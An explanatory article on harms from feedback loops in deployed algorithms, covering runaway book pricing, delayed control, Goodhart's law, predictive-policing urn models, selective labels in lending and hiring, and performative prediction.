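# Harms produced by feedback loops between deployed algorithms and their environments

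## What a feedback loop is and how it can cause harm

A feedback loop exists when a system's output changes something that later returns to the system as input. Many everyday algorithms are part of such loops. A bank's scoring model influences who gets a loan, and the bank later updates the model with those borrowers' repayment records. A video site's ranking influences what people watch, which in turn affects the ranking. Feedback can be useful, and engineers have long relied on it. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, dates the first devices for holding a liquid at a constant level to more than 2,000 years ago. But a loop can also make an otherwise harmless rule damaging, and inspecting the rule by itself will not always reveal the danger.

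### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

A case from bookselling shows the mechanism in a simple form. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his laboratory went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

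Eisen watched the page for the next week or so and worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

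Both rules make sense on their own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guesses that the second did not own the book and charged enough to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in. Either rule would have produced an ordinary price if the competing price had stayed fixed.

Each full round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, a rise of about 27%. That factor is the loop's gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. Here the deviation is the price itself, because zero is the only price that satisfies both rules at once. After n rounds the price is its starting value times 1.2684 to the power n, so it doubles in just under three rounds. The recorded prices fit this calculation closely. Early on Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 for bordeebook's copy, and eight more rounds at this gain bring it to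 within $50 of the peak. Starting from $134.97, the climb to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

Any gain above 1 has the same kind of result, because each round enlarges the deviation left by the last. A smaller gain only takes longer. If bordeebook had asked just 0.1% more than profnath, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have slowly fallen instead. Eisen also points out that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. Neither program learned anything, but a feedback loop only requires that a system's output affect its later input, and two fixed pricing rules were enough for that.

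### Open and closed loops

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control engineering textbook, calls a system closed loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle and open loop when something breaks that cycle. A single algorithm therefore runs in closed loop when its outputs affect its later inputs, and in open loop when they do not. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rain runs in open loop because the forecast does not affect the weather. A program that forecasts traffic and publishes the result runs in closed loop as soon as drivers change their routes in response.

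Amplifying feedback enlarges a deviation, as in the bookselling case. Corrective feedback shrinks a deviation from a target, as when a thermostat turns on the heating because a room is colder than the setting. Engineers call amplifying feedback "positive" and corrective feedback "negative", which causes confusion. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites other researchers who call a loop "negative" because its effect is bad, although it is positive in the engineers' sense. In that loop, people who leave prison have trouble getting credit and reoffend more often as a result.

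Pagan and colleagues warn that knowing whether feedback is amplifying or corrective isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Amplification often reaches a limit, such as a market with no customers left to win, and the system then settles. A system with corrective feedback may never settle, even if it is very simple, and delay is one common reason.

### How delay spoils a good correction

Consider a controller that tries to bring an error to zero. Write e(t) for the error at step t, and suppose that at every step the controller subtracts some multiple k of the error it sees:

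e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t)

The right-hand side equals (1 − k) times e(t), so the gain is 1 − k. The error shrinks toward zero when the gain is between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1, the controller removes the whole error in one step. At k = 1.5, it overshoots, but the system still settles because each overshoot is half the size of the previous error.

Now let the controller see the error one step late:

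e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1)

The same k = 1.5 now produces swings that grow without end, although nothing else has changed and the measurement is still perfectly accurate. In the table, both rules start from an error of 1 at step 0, with no error before it.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error seen at once | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.004 |
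| Error seen one step late | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 1 | −4.44 |

At step 2 the late controller has already pushed the error past zero, to −0.5. But it is still responding to the error of 1 from the step before, so it pushes the error down by another 1.5, to −2. By the time it responds to the overshoot, the error has grown, and it overcorrects that too.

If the error changes by a constant factor λ at each step, the second rule requires λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above one quarter, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per step. The swings shrink if k is below 1, repeat forever if k is exactly 1, and grow by a factor of about 1.22 per step if k is 1.5. For smaller positive k, the error fades without swinging. One step of delay has therefore cut the safe range of k from between 0 and 2 to between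 0 and 1.

Longer delays lower the upper limit on k further. With a delay of m steps, the error dies away only if k lies between 0 and 2 cos(mπ/(2m+1)). The upper limit is about 0.62 for two steps and about 0.15 for ten. Matsunaga (1999) gives this general condition in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, and Levin and May had published it in 1976 in a population biology journal. A controller that works from old information therefore has to make small corrections. Bechhoefer makes the same point about physical equipment, where delays occur almost everywhere and limit how strongly a feedback system can react.

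Waiting lines are a familiar example. *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) describes the Disneyland app, which shows visitors a moving average of recent waiting times instead of the current wait. Visitors go to the ride that looks quiet and find that others have done the same. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) models customers who prefer shorter queues but learn the queue lengths late. The queues even out if the delay is short enough, but above a certain delay they can alternately grow and shrink indefinitely. In the model, the queues stay steady under longer delays if the operator also tells customers how fast each queue is growing or shrinking and gives that information a suitable weight.

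### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Often a system can't measure what its owners or users care about, so it pursues a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Clicks stand in for satisfaction, citations for good science, and a credit score for the ability to repay a debt. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

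How badly a proxy fails when it is optimized depends on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and examines what happens to G among the options that score highest on M. In what the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law, raising M eventually stops improving G, while in the strong form it makes G worse.

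If the discrepancy between the measure M and the goal G follows a bell curve, there is little risk, because the correlation between M and G among the top scorers weakens extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than very large values of G, that correlation can turn negative, because the highest scores belong mostly to the options with the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for such cases. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between M and G, which most people would consider excellent, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

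Feedback may produce extreme discrepancies between an algorithm's test score and its true score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this possibility with a simulated recommender. Each item is a single number, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. After each item the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the program moves in that direction. The candidate programs differ only in how far they move. El-Mhamdi and Hoang scored 100,000 of them on a test that gave the user's original taste ten times its true weight, and so underestimated the drift. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the program with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986.

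El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this example suggestive but not compelling, and the size of the collapse should not be taken too seriously. Their scoring formula gives enormous credit for near-exact matches, so small differences between programs can change the total a great deal. The example is still useful because the test and the real conditions differed in only one number, the strength of the loop. A developer who tests on records collected in advance leaves the loop out altogether, because no user is there to respond.

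### Harm produced by a loop

Harm produced by a feedback loop is an outcome worse than the same algorithm would cause if its outputs did not return to it. Any harm that would remain without this return path does not come from the loop, even if the algorithm is part of one. If bordeebook's program had worked from a fixed list of competitors' prices, it would have added 27% once and stopped, so the loop accounted for practically all of the $23 million.

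An error that would occur without a feedback loop does not count as feedback harm, however serious its consequences. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes the case of Australia's "robodebt" system, which miscalculated social security overpayments and led the authorities to pursue vulnerable people for money. The calculations were wrong the first time the system ran, and preventing its outputs from affecting its later inputs would not have corrected them.

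Biased starting data can cause harm without a feedback loop. Baumann cites an algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs, which used the cost of their care as a proxy for how ill they were. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. That harm was present on the first day of use. A feedback loop would contribute to it if the patients whom the algorithm passed over then received less care, cost less, and therefore scored lower the following year.

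Harm from deliberate misuse is harder to separate from harm caused by the loop, because people who mean harm often exploit a loop. In 2014 thieves stole an actor's intimate photographs, and users circulated them on the social platform Reddit. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes how, as people clicked and voted for the pictures, the ranking system showed them to more people, who clicked and voted in turn. The theft and the posting were deliberate and would have injured the victim even on a site with no ranking, so only the additional exposure counts as harm from the loop. The size of that additional exposure is uncertain, since gossip websites and file-sharing servers also spread the pictures.

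The comparison also shows why it is not enough to check an algorithm for bias by examining its decisions at one moment, as developers often do. Such a check can measure bias in an adaptive system on any given day, but it leaves out how that day's decisions will alter the next day's inputs. To predict that, one needs to know where the decisions go. Matias and Wright probably go too far when they argue that adaptive algorithms cannot be tested in this way at all, because they work like mirrors and not like judges. One of their examples is a Chicago police list that gave priority to people who had already had more contact with the police.

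### Five places where a loop can close

Pagan and colleagues treat automated decision-making as a chain of steps and classify loops by the step that the decision feeds back into. Their five types cover all the examples they found in 24 recent papers. All five can occur when a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan.

The decision can change *who is sampled*, which here means who applies to the bank. If the bank refuses most applicants from one group, others in that group may stop applying. The bank then has less evidence for judging later applicants from that group.

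An algorithm's decision can change the person it is about. A loan that pays for a van or a training course may raise the borrower's income and therefore their ability to repay, while a refusal may leave an applicant poorer than before. Later data may describe applicants quite accurately and still record an inequality that earlier decisions helped to create.

The decision can also change *the measured features* without changing the person. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, whether or not their underlying finances have changed. Applicants can exploit this. Opening several lines of credit, for instance, may make someone look more creditworthy without making them better able to repay.

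*The outcome* is the fourth place. Suppose the model rates an applicant as risky and the bank grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps bring about the default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, opens with this case as a classic self-fulfilling prophecy. Pagan and colleagues add that the loop closes only if the default then goes back into the process, for example when the bank refits the model on data that include it.

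Finally, the decision can change *the model's training data*. The bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it lends to them, so when it wrongly refuses someone, its data do not record the mistake. Similarly, police record less of the crime in places they do not patrol. Retraining, or fitting the model again on data gathered since its deployment, creates this loop only if the bank's decisions affect what data it gathers. If the bank received the same information about every applicant regardless of its decision, it could retrain every night without creating this loop.

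All five loops can operate at once, and the bank's own figures may not be enough to tell them apart from each other or from an outside event. Fybish and Susnjak separate changes in the data that a model causes from changes that would have happened without it. A rise in defaults might come from a recession, from the interest rates that the model led the bank to charge, or from both. The remedy depends on the cause, since lower rates would help with the second but much less with the first.

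A feedback loop can also create a disparity instead of amplifying an existing one. Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of loop separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where a model decides whether to recommend a particular item. In one run, users who received no recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The groups began at almost equal size, but the group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. It then stayed at that size, so there was no runaway decline to alert anyone.

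In another run, the model began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations produced new information about what users liked, which fed back into the measured features, and after 50,000 steps the bias had disappeared. This result depends on the assumption that the new information was accurate. In a simulation where a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%, a model that started without bias learned from the altered clicks. Its estimates of users' interest settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

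## Algorithms that choose their own data

A bank has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, which is one case of a general problem. When a decision determines which cases are observed, the next model is trained on those cases, and the others cannot be used to correct it.

Predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is a much-studied example. Police records contain incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. Which incidents officers discover depends directly on where the software sends them.

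### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to a single officer who visits either area A or area B each day. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the mix stands for the crime recorded so far. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
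2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer discovered a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The goal is for an area with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols. The assumptions are generous, since the officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas and treats them alike.

Suppose that the two areas have the same crime rate. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution, a probability curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely. If it starts with six red balls and four black ones, the long-run share of red averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The crime rate affects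 only how fast the urn fills. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would eventually show that the rates were equal.

Now let area A have a crime rate of 10% and area B a rate of 11%. If x is the current share of red balls, the chance that the next new ball is red is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x))

At x = 0.5 this comes to 47.6%, which is also the correct share of patrols for area A. But the share of red keeps falling below that level, because the odds of red among new balls are always 10/11 of the odds in the urn. Once the urn is 47.6% red, the officer goes to area A less often, and the chance that the next new ball is red drops to 45.2%. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit all patrols go to area B, and that the same happens for any difference in crime rates, however small.

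The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and with such a small difference in crime rates it would take extremely long. If we ignore chance variation, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. For the share of red to fall from 50% to 10%, the urn would need about 31 billion times as many black balls as it started with. The drift is much faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also much faster when the system drops old records, because each new record then counts for more.

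The urn goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by visits. Nine crimes in 90 visits to one area and one crime in ten visits to another are evidence of the same crime rate, yet they add nine balls for the first area and one for the second.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data that Lum and Isaac compiled on Oakland, California, for *To predict and serve?* (2016). The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each past incident. Estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system with a limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of the patrols converged to 100%.

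Ensign and colleagues also replaced the urn with the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that several American police forces have used. They retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents and ran a one-year simulation 300 times. The busiest area's share fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. The urn therefore helps to explain why such forecasts drift away from true crime rates, but the share converges cleanly to 100% only in the simplified model.

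### Crimes that residents report

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas whether or not an officer is there. In an extended version of the urn, each day adds balls for reports from both areas, plus balls for any crime the officer discovers in the area visited. Let w be the weight of reports in the data, from 0 to 1, and let a and b be the true crime rates. If reports follow those rates, area A's long-run share x satisfies

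x = a(w + (1 − w)x) / [a(w + (1 − w)x) + b(w + (1 − w)(1 − x))]

This is a rearranged form of an equation that Ensign and colleagues derive. For the two busiest areas in Oakland it gives these values:

| Weight of residents' reports | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of patrols in the busiest area | 100% | 78% | 66% | 60% | 56.7% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents complete lock-in. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains, and it disappears only when discovered crimes have no weight. With equal weights, the error is only about three percentage points, compared with 43 when the data contain no reports. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, equal weights give area B 53.6% of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4%.

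### Discarding records to correct the count

Ensign and colleagues propose changing the records rather than the forecasting program. Whenever the officer discovers a crime, a second ball is drawn from the urn, and the new ball is added only if the second ball differs in colour from the first.

Suppose 90% of patrols go to area A and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 100 days the officer finds about nine crimes on 90 visits to area A and about one crime on ten visits to area B. The rule discards 90% of the crimes from area A and 10% of those from area B, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each. More generally, if x is the share of patrols that go to area A, and a and b are the crime rates in the two areas, area A adds balls at a rate of x × a × (1 − x) and area B at a rate of (1 − x) × b × x. The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio a to b regardless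 of where the patrols have gone. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people who had a higher chance of being in the sample.

With this filter, the urn converged to the correct split in the Oakland simulations. PredPol's forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around that split. If the records also include residents' reports, the filter applies only to crimes the police discovered.

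The filter corrects for how often officers visited an area, but not for what they did there. If officers searched more people in area A than in area B and so found twice as many crimes per visit, the filtered urn would give area A two thirds of the patrols even if both areas had the same amount of crime. The filter also requires some patrols in every area, since it can only reweight crimes that somebody found. When the data include reported crimes, those reports must also follow the true crime rates for the filter to work. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that discovered and reported crimes may not follow true rates, and that their solution might then fail.

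### From simulated patrols to real ones

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. That disparity came from the original police records, because no simulated patrol had yet added anything to them.

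In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted place and using the new totals in later forecasts. Predicted crime became more and more concentrated in the targeted places. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply to critics, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, points out that this would happen even if the original records were representative. The result does depend on officers finding more crime where the software sends them, and the 20% increase was an assumption.

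*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) notes PredPol's objection that its forecasts use neither drug offences nor arrests. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, reports that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions PredPol had issued to police, and that such software has had few independent reviews because the companies have not released their raw data.

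The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst on others, at random, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

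This result counts against the claim that algorithmic maps immediately make arrests more biased than an analyst's maps do, but it provides little evidence about a feedback loop that builds up over time. The forecasts used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, so arrests did not feed back into them. The design would also have hidden a slow effect, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same division, and any distortion that built up in the division's records could have influenced both kinds of map. The trial lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, and Brantingham and colleagues did not examine how patrols became concentrated over long use. Their comparison also could not show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day.

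The trial did measure one part of the feedback loop. Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were about double those inside the analyst's boxes, although total arrests in each division did not rise. More crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime were similar to those in the analyst's boxes in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). The additional arrests therefore seem to reflect better predictions rather than harsher policing. But if a department fed its arrests back into the software, the new data would still depend on the software's earlier choices. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrest data or focuses on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

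Patrols may also prevent crime. The feedback is then corrective, because later counts fall in the places officers patrol. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to only four arrests. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and by 24% in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. Whether patrols raise or lower the recorded count probably depends on the offence, since officers often discover drug possession themselves but usually learn of a burglary from the victim.

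### Unequal reporting and older methods

A system that uses only victims' reports avoids the feedback loop created by crimes that officers discover themselves, but it can still send officers to the wrong places. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents that asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. Between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime, depending on the district. Each day, a model similar to PredPol's picked the 50 cells, each one square kilometre, with the highest predicted crime.

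In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it predicted 126.1% of the true number. Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the predicted number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong cells within a district, because a district-wide rate doesn't show which streets have the most unreported crimes.

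These errors undermine the assumption that reports can keep a system accurate. Two areas with equal crime and the reporting rates of Usaquén and Kennedy would produce 32% and 68% of the reports, respectively, and a system that relied entirely on reports would divide its patrols in the same proportions. The errors are not harm from a feedback loop, because Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols that changed later data.

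Evaluations of predictive software also have to compare it with the methods it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. The study simulates 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, which vary the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports enter the data. One version of hot-spot policing uses the past month of records, as is common in practice, and another uses a year or more.

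All the methods showed signs of feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average shares of police in five. However, its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for one-month hot-spot policing and three for hot-spot policing with a longer history. PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in police share usually grew fastest under one-month hot-spot policing. By the last day, hot-spot policing with the longer history detected the most crime in six settings. A city that tested these systems for a few months might therefore choose one that does worse later.

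The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When they used all types of crime, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places that received a larger share of the police than of the crime were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. The simulation shows that the loop can shift patrols towards either Black or White neighbourhoods. It cannot establish which neighbourhoods Baltimore's police would over-patrol in practice, because it treated recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes in the city, applied one reporting rate everywhere and left out deterrence.

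People can produce a similar loop without any software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) describes an experiment in which 182 captains of Colombia's national police were paid for guessing which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could see the number of reports from each neighbourhood and the proportion of crimes that residents reported. They were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but 41% of the time when they needed to adjust for reporting. In another version, one city began with higher reporting rates, and each prediction raised future reporting in the chosen city. In that version, 37% of the captains became locked into overpredicting crime in the city that began with higher rates. A corrected algorithm did not improve the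 average prediction, because the captains who most needed the correction tended to override it.

In the policing research, only simulations and an experiment with fictitious neighbourhoods have covered the full loop, in which predictions affect the data used for later predictions. Field studies have measured separate parts of it, such as the doubled arrests in the Los Angeles boxes. The case for a runaway loop is strongest where officers discover most of the crime themselves and their records feed the next forecast, and much weaker where a system uses only burglary reports.

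### Loans, bail and job interviews

A lender cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas the police can still hear from residents about a street that no officer visits. Researchers call outcomes that are visible only for some decisions *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases that person. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds an example from medicine, where only patients who had a test can have a diagnosis based on it.

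*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example of how retraining can make the problem worse. A model accepts only people with a certain feature, and all of them have good outcomes. The best fit to those cases gives the feature the largest weight the model allows, because the data contain no rejected people whose outcomes could lower that weight.

Missing outcomes do not always distort a model. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that some standard methods, such as logistic regression, need no correction if a lender's past decisions depended only on information in its records. A problem arises if something else influenced the decisions, for instance if staff refused applicants because of court judgments that are missing from the model's data.

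Testing a new model on accepted applicants tends to overstate how well it will do on everyone who applies, because an earlier model rated those applicants least risky. Kozodoi and colleagues could check this because their data, unusually, included small loans that a lender had approved at random. Filling in likely outcomes for refused applicants improved the models only modestly. Correcting the test was more useful, and they estimate that using the corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

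*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) measured how much the choice of hiring algorithm matters, using applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% of them at the first screening. The paper compared the recruiters' choices with those of two models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Both models updated their training data with the outcomes of the applicants they selected.

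The standard model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model instead used the top of the plausible range for each applicant's chance. Between two applicants with the same prediction, it chose the one it had less evidence about, because interviewing that person would add more to the data.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
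|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants, to 4.2%. The exploring model more than doubled that share and still far outperformed the recruiters, though its hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the standard model's. The figures do not show how much of the fall under the standard model built up through retraining and how much was present from the start.

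Selective labels affected the study too. Li and colleagues ran both models on past applications and could update a model only with applicants whom the company had interviewed. They estimated each model's hiring rate from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if recruiters did not choose interviewees based on useful information missing from the data. To check, Li and colleagues compared applicants who got past strict screeners with those who got past lenient ones, since the company had assigned applications to screeners at random. The strict screeners' picks did no better, which suggests that the screeners had no such information.

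## Predictions that change what they predict

Decisions can shape an algorithm's data by determining which outcomes anyone records, but predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. A published traffic forecast can be self-negating, because drivers crowd onto the road it predicts will be clear. Visitors to a video platform tend to watch what it displays prominently, so the platform's predictions about what they will watch can be self-fulfilling.

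*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast p and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes p. If R has no jumps, then R(p) = p for at least one value of p, and publishing that value gives a correct forecast. The argument doesn't show how to find such a forecast, or whether the outcome it leads to is good.

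### From a model to the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. The standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying it, and the rule that leads from θ to D(θ) is the *distribution map*. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

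PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice in this formula, because changing them alters both the predictions and the people or events that the predictions concern. This leads to two different ideas of a best model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data from its deployment better. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest possible, with every candidate measured on the data that it would itself produce.

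Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, explain why stability is easier to check than optimality. A developer can deploy a model, collect data, refit, and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know what data every other model would have produced. The survey also points out that the basic theory makes a simplifying assumption that the environment has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it.

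### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. It may help to think of the coin as a borrower who either defaults (y = 1) or repays (y = 0). Borrowers belong to one of two groups, x = 1 or x = −1. The model predicts a default rate of 1/2 + θx, and the true rate is

1/2 + μx + εθx

Here μ is the difference that exists without any model, and ε is the strength of the predictions' influence. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the group with x = 1 would default 60% of the time if the model treated everyone alike, and more often if the model rated the group as risky.

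Under squared loss, the best prediction for a group is its average outcome. Refitting the model to the data from its last deployment therefore gives

θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

A model trained on data from before any deployment has θ = 0.1. Repeated retraining gives 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and θ converges to the stable model's value of μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. The gain of the loop is ε, so each round reduces the distance to the stable value to 30% of what it was.

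To find the optimal model, split the performative risk into two parts. The squared gap between the predicted and the actual rate is (μ + εθ − θ)². The remaining loss is the variance of the outcome, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², which comes from chance and would remain even if the predicted rate were exactly right. The two parts add up to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25.

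| Model | θ | Predicted default rate when x = 1 | Actual rate | Loss from wrong rate | Loss from chance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| First trained model | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.0009 | 0.2331 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

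The optimal model overstates the default rate by 7.5 percentage points but still has the lower loss, because it makes people more predictable. A group that defaults 67.5% of the time is easier to predict than one that defaults 64.3% of the time. The other group's rate falls to 32.5%, so the gap between the groups is 35 points, compared with 20 if the model treated everyone alike.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering performative risk *learning* (fitting current conditions better) and *steering* (moving people towards conditions that are easier to predict). If the bank replaces the stable model with the optimal one, the improvement comes entirely from steering. On the existing data, the loss rises from 0.2296 to 0.2411, but the change in borrowers' behaviour then lowers it by 0.0161, to 0.2250.

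The example also separates the effect of a self-fulfilling prediction from that of a feedback loop. A bank that deployed the first trained model and never retrained it would raise the default rate in the riskier group from 60% to 63%. Retraining adds another 1.3 points. The loop's share of the total increase equals ε, so here the loop causes 30% of the harm and the first deployment causes the rest.

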